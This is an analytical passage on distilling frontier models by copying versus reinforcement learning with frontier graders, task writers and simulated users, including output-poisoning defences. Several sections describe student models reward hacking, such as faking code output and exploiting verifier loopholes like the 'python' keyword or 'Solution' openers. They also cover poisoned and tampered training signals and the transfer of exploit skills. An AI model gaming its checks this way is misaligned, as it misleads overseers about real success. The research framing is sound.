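The providers' counts show how much text they sent, but not how much better the student models became because of it. To compare the helper roles with copying, we need a measure of what a role adds. Let $S_0$ be the student's success rate on new tasks when the developer trains it as well as possible without the frontier model, and $S$ its success rate when the frontier model helps in some role. The capability that the role transfers is

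$$\Delta = S - S_0$$

Suppose reinforcement learning on public tasks raises a refund agent's success rate from 30 to 50 per cent, and adding a frontier grader raises it to 52. The grader has transferred 2 of the 22 percentage points the agent gained.

The argument that a helper transfers more than a demonstrator has five premises:

- Copying can't take a student beyond what the teacher shows.
- Reinforcement learning can take it further.
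- A frontier model that helps supplies something the developer would otherwise lack.
- The student already succeeds at the tasks some of the time.
- The developer can afford the computing.

### What a recording can't teach

A student that perfectly copied the teacher's refund-desk recordings would repeat the teacher's mistakes and learn only from situations the teacher encountered. A strong teacher never cancels a booking before asking for the reason, so its recordings don't show how to correct that mistake. In reinforcement learning, the student practises in the situations its own errors create.

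A small student is limited by how much it can learn from a demonstration well before it is limited by the teacher's ability, so a bigger teacher is not always better. Javaheri and colleagues had a 7B Qwen model copy several teachers, then measured its accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 70.0 per cent before training, 80.1 per cent after copying a 14B teacher and 80.4 per cent after copying a 7B teacher. Copying the newer Qwen3-14B lowered it to 54.4 per cent. Part of that fall may be because Qwen3 models tend to reason at length and the tests cut answers off at 2,048 tokens. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reports that demonstrations from a 7B model trained to teach produced better students than the reasoning of far larger models.

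Demonstrations may also lose value over time. Zhu Wenjia, responsible for post-training at ByteDance, gave this as one reason its Seed team doesn't distil, according to IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026). He expects models to do more of their thinking in internal numbers instead of readable text, which would make the reasoning that others can collect stranger and less useful. He also said that a few trillion tokens of distilled data improve a model so quickly that the team can no longer tell how good its pretraining was. Yet he called distillation the easiest way to release a strong model within months. His point about readable reasoning doesn't apply to tests or grades, which a developer can use without knowing how the frontier model arrived at them.

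### Copying and reinforcement learning on the same questions

Javaheri and colleagues also made the most direct comparison of copying and reinforcement learning. They trained eight small base models (pretrained only) on the same mathematics questions in both ways. For copying, a teacher wrote one solution to each question and the student trained on it once. For reinforcement learning, GRPO rewarded attempts whose final answer matched the key. The teacher was a 14B Qwen model that had itself learned by reinforcement learning, or a 1.5B one for the smallest student. They also trained five of the students by copying followed by reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on the three tests, in per cent.

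| Student | Untrained | Copying | Reinforcement learning | Copying, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |
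| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

Reinforcement learning beat copying for seven of the eight students, by 28 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 1 to 5 points for the other six. Two attempts to improve copying didn't close the gap. Keeping only the teacher's correct solutions added less than a point for the 0.5B and 7B Qwen students, and training the 0.5B student on the recordings several times made it slightly worse.

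The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tended to answer by writing a Python program and then making up its output. The final answers were often right, so reinforcement learning that checked only those answers rewarded the habit. Copying the teacher's solutions removed it because they contained no code.

The evidence is mixed for models with 32 billion parameters. Javaheri and colleagues tested models that other groups had trained. The best one trained by reinforcement learning scored 93.6 per cent, compared with 91.4 for one trained to copy DeepSeek-R1. Another model, trained by reinforcement learning on easier questions, scored only 85.1. These models differ in more than the training method, so the scores don't show which method is better.

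The results support the premise that reinforcement learning can go further than copying, at least for small models and mathematics with known answers. They don't show that a frontier model transfers more as a helper, because the experiment didn't measure transfer from a task writer, a grader or a simulated user. The students in the reinforcement-learning column had only questions and an answer key, with no help from a stronger model, so that column is $S_0$. Relative to $S_0$, copying followed by reinforcement learning transferred 0.5 to 1.3 points to the Qwen students, 6.2 to Llama and 6.8 to Gemma.

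The teacher's knowledge seems to matter. In a related test, Javaheri and colleagues trained the 3B Llama student on demonstrations from another 3B Llama model. After reinforcement learning, it was no better than a student that had not been trained on any demonstrations.

### Why the two methods produce different students

Both methods bring the student's distribution of answers $\pi$ closer to a target, but they measure the distance differently. With enough recordings, copying minimises the distance on the left, where $p_T$ is the teacher. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied answers minimises the distance on the right:

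$$D(p_T\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y p_T(y)\log\frac{p_T(y)}{\pi(y)} \qquad\qquad D(\pi\,\|\,p^*) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

Here $p^*(y)$ is proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the size of the bonus. As $\beta$ shrinks, $p^*$ approaches an ideal teacher that gives only right answers, all equally often.

Suppose a question has two right solutions, A and B, and one wrong one, C. The ideal teacher gives A half the time and B half the time. One student always gives A. Another gives A 40 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent and C 20 per cent.

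| Student | Distance that copying minimises | Distance that reinforcement learning minimises | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | Infinite, because it never gives B | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 100% |
| A, B and sometimes C | log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22 | Infinite, because it sometimes gives C | 80% |

Copying favors a student that covers everything the teacher does, even if it makes some errors, whereas reinforcement learning favors a student that always does one thing that works. Javaheri and colleagues offer this difference as an explanation of why copying produced less accurate students and, more tentatively, why those students had a wider range of solutions.

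### When the student never succeeds

Accuracy doesn't show how wide that range is, so Javaheri and colleagues also measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a question is right. If the student solves question $q$ with probability $p_q$ on each try, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over } q \text{ of } \left[1-(1-p_q)^k\right]$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A student with a 50 per cent chance of solving each question has a pass@1 of 50 per cent, and so does one that always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. With eight attempts per question, the first student reaches 99.6 per cent, while the second stays at 50. GRPO could teach the first student something from almost every question, but could teach the second nothing.

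Since nobody knows $p_q$ exactly, researchers estimate it from a sample. If $c$ of $n$ answers to a question are right, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the sample include a right one. Javaheri and colleagues drew 256 answers to each question and reported results up to $k=128$. If 2 of the 256 are right, pass@1 is 0.8 per cent and pass@128 is 75 per cent.

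Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 more than copying did, but copying raised pass@k more at high values of $k$. Copying thus enabled the student to find new solutions, while reinforcement learning made it more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach. Copying first and then using reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy and, in some cases, a higher pass@k. According to Javaheri and colleagues, DeepSeek ran three cycles of copying followed by reinforcement learning with its own models, and each improved model generated better demonstrations for the next cycle.

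The case for using a frontier model as a helper, rather than copying its trajectories, is weaker when the student can barely do the task at the start. The Llama and Gemma students, which gained most from copying trajectories before reinforcement learning, started at 2 and 11 per cent accuracy, while the Qwen students in the same test started at 24 per cent or more. A low start doesn't always prevent learning, since Llama-3.1-8B went from 16 to 65 per cent by reinforcement learning alone. But if the student never succeeds at a task, a yes-or-no grader gives it no reward to learn from, whereas a single demonstration can show it a solution.

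A helper could avoid this problem without demonstrating anything. A task generator can write easier versions of a task, as in Envs-FORGE, and a grader can give partial credit for reaching a subgoal. None of the studies above compared these remedies with a short stage of copying trajectories.

### The same comparison for agents

SynthAgent comes closest to a direct comparison on agent tasks. A student that practised on tasks written by Qwen3-235B learned more than one that imitated Qwen3-235B's trajectories on the same tasks, and it even outperformed Qwen3-235B on telecom. This supports the premise that reinforcement learning can take a student past its teacher. However, the models were open, and the student that practised also had Qwen3-30B as grader and simulated user in every rollout, so the two students differed in the amount of help they received as well as the kind.

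Other work compares versions of reinforcement learning with one another. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *What and When to Distill*, trained a 7B Qwen model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They point out that only two or three of the dozen actions in a typical ALFWorld attempt really change anything. To share out the credit better, they use a copy of the student that reads what the environment returned after each action. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the student gives to one of its own tokens, and $\pi_T(y)$ the probability that the better-informed copy gives it. The token's share of the update is multiplied by

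$$w = \left(\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{\pm 1}$$

within fixed limits, with the plus sign for a rollout that did better than its group and the minus sign for one that did worse. If the feedback raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, a good rollout reinforces that token 1.5 times as strongly, and a bad one discourages it only two thirds as strongly. The reward still decides the direction.

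Plain GRPO succeeded on 75.3 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 64.1 per cent of WebShop tasks. The best of the other pure reinforcement-learning methods reached 85.8 and 77.8 per cent, and the new method reached 90.0 and 80.1. The comparison included no system that cloned a stronger model's trajectories, so it doesn't show how well copying would have worked. But the results show that a developer can get large gains on agent tasks from information that its own environments return, and each of these gains raises $S_0$ and leaves less for a frontier model to add.

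### What the developer would otherwise lack

The premise about scarcity has the least support. If an open model or a simple program can do a helper's work equally well, the frontier model's $\Delta$ in that role is zero, however much the student improves.

Several results suggest that these roles may not need a frontier model. SWE-smith trained students as well with rule-made faults as with model-written ones, smaller models fine-tuned on human messages simulated users better than frontier models did, and grading by a student's own majority vote came within 2 points of grading by Claude Sonnet 5.5. The strongest evidence for using a frontier model comes from Agent World Model, where GPT-5's grading added 5.9 points to the 8B student's BFCLv3 score. That is probably an upper limit on what the grading transferred there, because an open grader might have produced some of the gain. Frontier models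 also build better environments from scratch, but no one has measured how much that helps a student.

Good tasks may be hard to buy in a country with few data vendors, as Kevin Xu argues about China, so a frontier model that can generate them could be worth more to a laboratory there than to an American rival. Demonstrations are easier to find, since open models such as Kimi K2.5 can supply them too.

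### Who pays for the attempts

The Frontier Model Forum describes distillation as a cheap and computationally efficient way to transfer skills. The developer pays for a recorded trajectory once, and training on it takes one pass over the text. In reinforcement learning, a student that makes 80 attempts at a single task, each 10,000 tokens long, generates 800,000 tokens.

Javaheri and colleagues ran into this limit. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters by copying, but for reinforcement learning on models above 3 billion they had to rely on versions that others had already trained. Larger developers can spend more, but some of them are short of chips. The Straits Times says that distillation can't remove the need for advanced computing power, and Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* notes that training remains expensive even when a developer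 reuses the answers it has bought. With the hybrid route, a developer pays the provider less but needs more computing on its own chips, which is a disadvantage for a Chinese laboratory under export controls.

On-policy distillation cuts this cost. The student writes its own attempts, and the teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) argues that feedback on every token makes training much more efficient. Zhipu does this with earlier versions of GLM-5 as teachers. To use a closed model as the teacher, a developer would need the probabilities it assigns to the student's text, which an API may not return.

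### Frontier tokens per rollout

The frontier model can do far less of the work than the student. Suppose an agent task takes 20 steps, and at each step the agent writes 500 tokens and reads a 500-token result. The API receives the whole history again at every step. A frontier model that demonstrates the task writes 10,000 tokens and rereads 0, 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 19,000 tokens, for a total of 190,000. Recording the demonstration therefore uses about 200,000 frontier tokens.

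Writing a task as in Envs-FORGE takes 23,000 to 29,000 tokens, including the generator's input. If the student attempts the task eight times in each of ten passes through the data, those tokens are spread over 80 rollouts. The figures below also assume that a grader reads each finished rollout once, that a simulated passenger speaks five times, and that the conversation she can see grows by 400 tokens each time.

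| Frontier model's work | Frontier tokens |
|---|---|
| Demonstrating the task | About 200,000 per recording |
| Grading every rollout | About 20,000 per rollout |
| Playing the passenger | About 6,000 per rollout |
| Writing the task, as in Envs-FORGE | 284–360 per rollout |
| Writing the task, as in CLI-Gym | About 17,000 per rollout |

By this count, one recording uses as many frontier tokens as several hundred rollouts on a generated task. The gap in money is smaller because providers usually charge less for text that a model rereads. If we count only the 10,000 tokens the demonstrator writes, the recording costs about 30 times a rollout's share of the Envs-FORGE task.

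The result depends heavily on how often each task is reused. If a student masters a task after three passes, it has made only 24 attempts, and each attempt's share of the task rises to between 950 and 1,200 tokens. Adding a frontier grader removes most of the saving, because the grader's reading costs at least 55 times as much as a rollout's share of an Envs-FORGE task.

The comparison also omits the cost of creating the tasks that the demonstrator solves. A developer who has a frontier model write a task and then solve it pays for both steps. If the tasks come from a public set such as SWE-smith, the hybrid route uses no new frontier tokens.

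### Why one bit can be worth more than a thousand

Another way to compare the routes is to count information. A verdict that comes out "yes" with probability $p$ carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when yes and no are equally likely, and only 0.14 bits if the student succeeds 2 per cent of the time. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits.

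For a demonstration, the information is the student's surprise at the teacher's text, which is the cloning loss measured in bits:

$$I = -\sum_t m_t\log_2 \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

A 10,000-token demonstration carries 5,000 bits if the student's average surprise is half a bit per token. Matching that would take at least 5,000 yes-or-no grades, since each carries at most one bit. Javaheri and colleagues cite a similar argument from earlier work, which estimated that reinforcement learning provides roughly one bit per attempt and supervised learning provides tens to thousands of bits per example.

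These numbers imply a large advantage for copying, but experiments don't show one. In Agent World Model, GPT-5 gave roughly 98,000 verdicts, each with three possible values, so together they carried at most 156,000 bits (about 19 kilobytes), about as much information as 31 of the recordings above. The 8B student trained with them gained 12 points on BFCLv3, and could get roughly half of that gain from the tests alone. Nobody has trained the same student on 31 recordings for comparison.

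Much of the information in a recorded trajectory is about wording. The student can't easily predict whether the teacher will open with "Why" or "May", but the choice hardly matters to the passenger. A grader's verdict carries less information, but it depends entirely on whether the attempt succeeded.

The student's attempts also produce information that doesn't come from the frontier model. Lookups return records, faulty calls return errors, and test runs show whether an attempt worked. If a frontier model writes one test, running it on 80 attempts can give up to 80 bits about what works without another request to that model.

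A verdict likewise adds only information that the tests don't already provide. If a frontier grader agrees with the database check 95 per cent of the time, its verdict adds at most $H(0.05) \approx 0.29$ bits. But the disagreements include the cases a developer cares about, such as an agent that cancels a booking without permission. Counting bits gives an upper limit on how much information the student received from the frontier model, but doesn't measure how useful that information was.

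### OpenAI's test with cyberattack skills

In November 2026, OpenAI published an experiment relevant to dangerous capabilities. A model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra carried out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One student model trained on its exact reasoning, while an identical student trained on the answers, tool calls and reasoning summaries that an ordinary user would see. Both students then received a small amount of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions.

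OpenAI measured the students on SEC-bench Pro and on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reproduces the scores from OpenAI's chart for the largest thinking budget, about 520,000 tokens:

| Test | Stage of training | Saw summaries | Saw exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After copying | 13.9% | 20.3% |
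| | After reinforcement learning as well | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After copying | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| | After reinforcement learning as well | 30.6% | 38.4% |

After reinforcement learning, the result reversed with less thinking: on a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the student that had seen summaries scored 18.0 per cent on ExploitBench, and the one that had seen exact reasoning scored 13.6 per cent. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage of exact reasoning persisted at higher budgets, but according to OKDIARIO, after reinforcement learning it held only at the largest budget tested.

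OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. Its figures support this for a student with plenty of computing available for each problem, but they also show that a student can gain a lot without the reasoning. On SEC-bench Pro, light reinforcement learning raised the summary student by 29.1 points, while seeing the exact reasoning added 11.8 points before reinforcement learning and 7.8 after it. The experiment included no student trained by reinforcement learning alone, so we can't tell how much the visible answers contributed.

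The teacher did only permitted work in this experiment, yet the students got better at attacking software, so a provider would not prevent this kind of transfer by refusing requests for attacks. Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder because code can check whether an exploit worked. A developer with a supply of vulnerable programs needs no frontier grader to train this skill, and a frontier model could help make those programs while doing what looks like ordinary work on software faults.

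OpenAI didn't test whether generated tasks, grades or simulated users help. Both of its students copied a demonstrator, and it compared two amounts of detail in the demonstrations. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's usage policies, revised on the same day, forbid generating tasks and grading by name, but don't name simulating users. Customers may not use its models or their output to write training data or tasks, grade or rank responses, or select data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's, even if they are working for someone else and train no model themselves.

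### The missing experiment

A direct test would train copies of the same student, each with the same budget in money for frontier-model help in one of the four roles. All copies would start from the same public set of tasks with tests. Customer service suits this test best, because training a refund agent requires tasks, grades and a simulated passenger as well as an agent to imitate.

Suppose the budget is $1,000 and the frontier model costs $1.25 per million tokens that it reads and $10 per million that it writes. With the token counts above, the money would buy roughly this:

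| Spent on | What $1,000 buys |
|---|---|
| Cloned trajectories | 3,000 recordings |
| Generated tasks | At least 3,500 tasks, enough for 280,000 rollouts |
| Grading | 40,000 verdicts |
| Simulated users | 100,000 conversations |

Interpreting the results requires training three more versions of the student. The first would train by reinforcement learning on the public tasks with no frontier help, which gives $S_0$. The second would use a good open model instead of the frontier model in each helper role, to show whether an open model could give the same help. For the third, half the money would go to recorded trajectories and half to helper work, because copying followed by reinforcement learning did best in mathematics.

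The test has to be large and independent of the frontier model. If success rates are near 50 per cent, detecting a 3-point difference between two students takes about 2,200 test conversations with each. People should play at least some of the passengers, since Suh and colleagues' plainest simulated user produced an assistant that models preferred but people didn't. The frontier model that supplied the training help shouldn't grade the results, because a student can learn to produce what a particular grader scores highly.

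Students trained with the same API budget still use very different amounts of compute. Copying 3,000 trajectories requires training on 30 million tokens, while 280,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each require generating 2.8 billion. The experiment should therefore run once with a budget that covers only the API and once with a budget that also covers compute. Generated tasks could be the better choice for a lab with idle chips even if a lab short of chips would gain more from copying trajectories.

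## Whether defences that act on model outputs still work

Altering a frontier model's outputs should have little effect on a student that trains only on its own outputs. This holds for most output-based defences when the frontier model writes tasks or plays the user, but not when it grades, because an altered grade directly changes the student's reward.

### How the output-based countermeasures work

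Most providers hide their models' reasoning and show customers only a summary or the answer. In OpenAI's test with cyberattack skills, the student model trained on summaries still learned a good deal, but at the largest thinking budget it did worse than the one trained on the exact reasoning.

Antidistillation sampling changes the words while the model is writing them. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025), the provider keeps a small model, the proxy, as a stand-in for whatever student a competitor might train. It nudges the proxy's weights in the direction that makes the proxy worse at some task, such as mathematics, and checks which next tokens become more likely as a result. Training on those tokens would push a student in the same bad direction. Each token $v$ therefore gets a harm score $\Delta(v)$, which is how fast its log-probability rises under the nudge. The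 frontier model then draws its next token with probability

$$p'(v) \propto p_T(v)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda \Delta(v)}$$

where $\tau$ is the sampling temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the poisoning. Suppose the model at the refund desk would open its message with "Why" 70 per cent of the time, "May" 20 per cent and "Could" 10 per cent. If $\tau$ is 1 and $\lambda\Delta$ is 1.5 for "May" and 0 for the others, the probability of "May" rises to 53 per cent. The message still makes sense to the passenger, but it is worse training material.

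Poisoning also lowers the teacher's accuracy somewhat. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), when poisoning reduced the teacher's accuracy by about 20 per cent, the student lost about 40 per cent and was worse than before it copied anything. Raising the temperature until the teacher lost the same amount of accuracy barely hurt the student. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) aims to avoid this loss by linking the randomness in the answers that different accounts receive. Each customer still gets answers of normal quality, but a developer who collects answers through many accounts learns less from each additional account.

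A watermark or fingerprint is a pattern in the text that a student picks up by copying it, so the provider can later test a suspect model for the pattern. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the model's reasoning before the customer sees it, to plant a mark or make the text less useful for training. The rewriting cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent. The mark remained detectable after a simulated attacker filtered or paraphrased the text, which also made the student much less accurate. Javaheri and colleagues are more doubtful about such marks, because rephrasing often destroys subtle patterns in text.

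In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), providers can vary their answers, limit the depth of the reasoning, reach correct answers by different routes, make the style inconsistent, or send suspected operators to a weaker model without telling them. Another suggestion is differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to the outputs, though stronger protection makes the model less accurate. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes so that they don't unknowingly measure the wrong one.

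### What reinforcement learning does to a poisoned student

Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on students that first copied a teacher and then trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO) against an answer key. The first student was Qwen2.5-0.5B, and its teacher was a 1.5B Qwen model. Using a 3B Qwen model as the proxy, they poisoned the teacher's solutions at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy on the training questions by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. They repeated the two weaker strengths with a 3B Llama student and a 7B Qwen teacher. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, in per cent.

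| Poisoning | Teacher's loss of accuracy | Qwen student, after copying | Qwen student, after reinforcement learning | Llama student, after copying | Llama student, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying at all | – | – | 40.3 | – | 24.3 |
| None | 0 | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Low | 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Mild | 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| High | 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

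Mild poisoning left the Qwen student 7.3 points behind after copying, but reinforcement learning closed the gap. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence can look effective only because researchers stop measuring too early. Heavy poisoning did lasting damage, but it also cost the teacher 86 per cent of its accuracy, and no provider could sell such a model. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10 per cent loss would be too much.

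The Qwen result is weaker evidence than it looks, because copying clean solutions before reinforcement learning gave this student only 0.3 points more than reinforcement learning alone. A defence therefore had almost no gain to remove. The same student and training recipe reached 41.6 per cent in an earlier comparison, so differences of about a point between runs mean little.

The defence worked better on the Llama student, which gained more from copying. Copying clean text added 3.6 points to the result of reinforcement learning alone, while copying poisoned text left the student 2.0 to 2.9 points below that result. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that this may simply be the effect of a worse teacher.

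Neither experiment tests the hybrid route. Both students copied the teacher's solutions, and the reinforcement learning used an answer key rather than a frontier model. The experiments suggest that the Qwen student recovered because its later reward came from a source the provider couldn't influence. A developer who relies on a frontier model for grades doesn't have that protection.

### The same countermeasures against a helper

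The task generator's text doesn't enter the student's loss, so poison designed for a student that copies its teacher can't reach the student's weights directly, but it can still spoil the tasks. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows that antidistillation sampling sometimes produces mixed languages and malformed fragments even when the final answer is right. A malformed token that a reader could overlook can stop test code from running. A developer who runs each task's reference solution would discard the broken tasks and generate more. The developer would also notice a switch to a weaker model, because more environments would fail to start.

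Validation could miss subtler faults, such as a lenient test or a batch of tasks that never requires the agent to refuse. Both also occur without sabotage, so the developer could not easily tell whether one was deliberate.

A provider could use a watermark in the wording of its tasks to recognise a published task set, but the student doesn't learn to write that wording. In principle, the provider could put a mark in what the tests reward, for example by accepting a refund only if the agent files it under one unusual reason code. The student would then learn to use that code from its own successful attempts. There seems to be no published experiment on this, and a developer who read the tests could find the mark.

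When the frontier model plays the passenger, poisoned wording acts as noise in the conversation. In Bao and colleagues' experiment, training with a customer who spoke inaudible sentences made the agent worse on one test but not the other. An altered reply could do more harm. If the passenger denies being ill although her brief says she has the flu, a careful agent refuses the refund and gets a reward of 0. The developer has the brief, so a small model could compare the passenger's lines with it and discard conversations that conflict.

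Hiding a frontier model's reasoning does little to stop developers from using it as a grader, because they can train a student on the scores alone. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can also ask a grader to explain its whole method, and that the explanation reveals reasoning worth copying.

Antidistillation sampling also can do little when the output is one word. If the grader would output "Yes" with a probability of 0.98, the harm scores for "Yes" and "No", multiplied by $\lambda$, must differ by 3.9 just to make the two equally likely. The harm score also estimates what would happen if a student trained on writing the word "Yes", which this student never does. *ADS-C* (2026), a version for classifiers, never changes the most likely label, so a student that copies only the labels learns exactly as much as it would without the defence. Such a defence would therefore leave a yes-or-no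 verdict unchanged, although it could distort scores that a developer computes from the grader's probabilities, as Shen and colleagues do.

In the table, "tested" means that an experiment covers the combination at least in part. Everything else is inference from how the training works.

| Countermeasure | Copying trajectories | Writing tasks | Grading | Playing the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding or summarising reasoning | Student gains less (tested) | No effect | No effect on a bare score | No effect |
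| Antidistillation sampling | Student gains less, but reinforcement learning can undo the damage (tested) | Faulty code, mostly caught by running it | Changes only close verdicts | Odd wording, which the student reads but doesn't learn to write |
| Watermark or fingerprint | Detectable in the student (tested) | Marks the task files | No transfer found between model families (tested) | Lost, unless the agent repeats the words |
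| Altered answers | Student gains less (tested) | Broken tasks caught, lenient tests may slip through | Changes the reward directly (errors tested, deliberate tampering not) | A good agent may fail, but a check against the brief would find it |
| Silent switch to a weaker model | Worse demonstrations | More faulty environments (tested), effect on the student unknown | Weak graders can make the student worse (tested) | Small effect in one test, larger with complicated briefs (tested) |

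The finding on fingerprints and grades comes from Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. Their students, a 1B Llama and a 1.7B Qwen model, wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that had been given a favourite animal, such as the elephant. It scored each list by how likely the judge itself would have been to write that list. The student saw only its own lists and trained on the scores with GRPO. For comparison, a second run used a judge that preferred a different animal.

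In 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, the student's own preference moved reliably towards its judge's animal. Removing only the difference between the two judges' scores eliminated the effect. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent.

A provider may not be able to mark students this way. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family, and a closed frontier model would normally be from a different family than the open student it grades. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that biased judges can also pass on traits through labels that say which of two answers is better, but leaves open whether this works between different model architectures.

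### When the provider changes the verdicts

Grading is in principle more exposed to tampering than copying is, because a single verdict decides whether training makes a whole rollout more or less likely, while copying spreads a provider's influence over thousands of tokens, most of which matter little. Suppose one of eight refund attempts is right. With correct verdicts, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If the provider rejects the right attempt and accepts a wrong one, those two attempts swap advantages, so changing two words trains the student towards a wrong attempt and away from the right one.

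How much damage this does depends on the pattern of the alterations. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that the grader accepts a wrong attempt and $\rho^-$ the probability that it rejects a right one. If $r^*$ is the correct reward (0 or 1) and $\tilde r$ the reward the student receives, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

The first term is the same for right and wrong attempts, so comparing attempts within the group removes it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that the learning signal is then multiplied by $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the grader's two error rates. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the signal further. If an otherwise perfect grader reverses a random 10 per cent of its verdicts, $J$ is 0.8. At 50 per cent, $J$ is zero and the student learns nothing. Above 50 per cent, $J$ is negative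 and training favours wrong attempts.

In practice, student models often still learn well when some of their grades are randomly wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers, the programs or models that decide whether an attempt is right. In one study, a 7B Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of questions scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent when trained without errors. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when the rewards for 30 per cent of questions were reversed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is closer to what a provider could do, because it includes reversals of single verdicts. Reversing 10 per cent of verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

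Wrongly accepting attempts does more harm than wrongly rejecting them. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5B model trained by GRPO averaged 48.4 per cent on six tests with a clean verifier, 47.8 when the verifier wrongly rejected 10 per cent of right answers, and 46.8 when it wrongly accepted 10 per cent of wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) found the same pattern on Python programming with a 3B model. The model solved 20.8 per cent of the problems when trained without verifier errors. At $J=0.3$, it solved 16.0 per cent when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 per cent when most were wrong acceptances.

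*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that students tolerate wrong labels so well, arguing that earlier experiments looked reassuring mainly because some of the supposedly wrong labels were right. Gupta and Joshi report that when the wrong answer keys were the model's own mistakes, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10 per cent of the keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Consistent errors seem to do more harm than random ones.

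A student can learn to exploit a consistent error in its grader. In Gupta and Joshi's arithmetic experiment, a verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the student's accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a clean verifier. When another such loophole worked only half the time, the student didn't exploit it. Students also exploit errors that nobody planned. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a student ended up writing only openers such as "Solution", which its judge, an open 72B Qwen model, kept rewarding. A provider could create such a loophole on purpose, but only around something the student already writes fairly often. The change can also be very narrow. Yue and Vance showed that altering twelve of 750 verdicts made a student refuse almost a whole category of questions it could answer.

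The developer's best protection is a reward that the provider can't alter. At the refund desk, the database check would expose a grader that calls a cancelled booking a failure. To test the verdicts that no such check covers, the developer could include attempts whose correct verdict it already knows. If the provider reverses 10 per cent of verdicts at random, the chance that 50 known attempts are all graded correctly is about 0.5 per cent. If it alters only the 1.6 per cent of verdicts that concern one topic, the chance is about 45 per cent, and if none of the known attempts covers that topic, all 50 will be graded correctly. The agencies say that some Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect countermeasures.

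Correcting for wrong verdicts is harder than detecting them. Noise correction, which adjusts training for known error rates, recovered up to 6.7 points in mathematics, but it assumes random errors and fails when wrong labels follow the student's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment that switched to a trusted verifier every tenth step. Students that had stopped improving then improved slowly, but preventing a collapse required the trusted verifier every second step. If a developer trains a local reward model on tampered verdicts, the damage carries over to every later run that uses the model.

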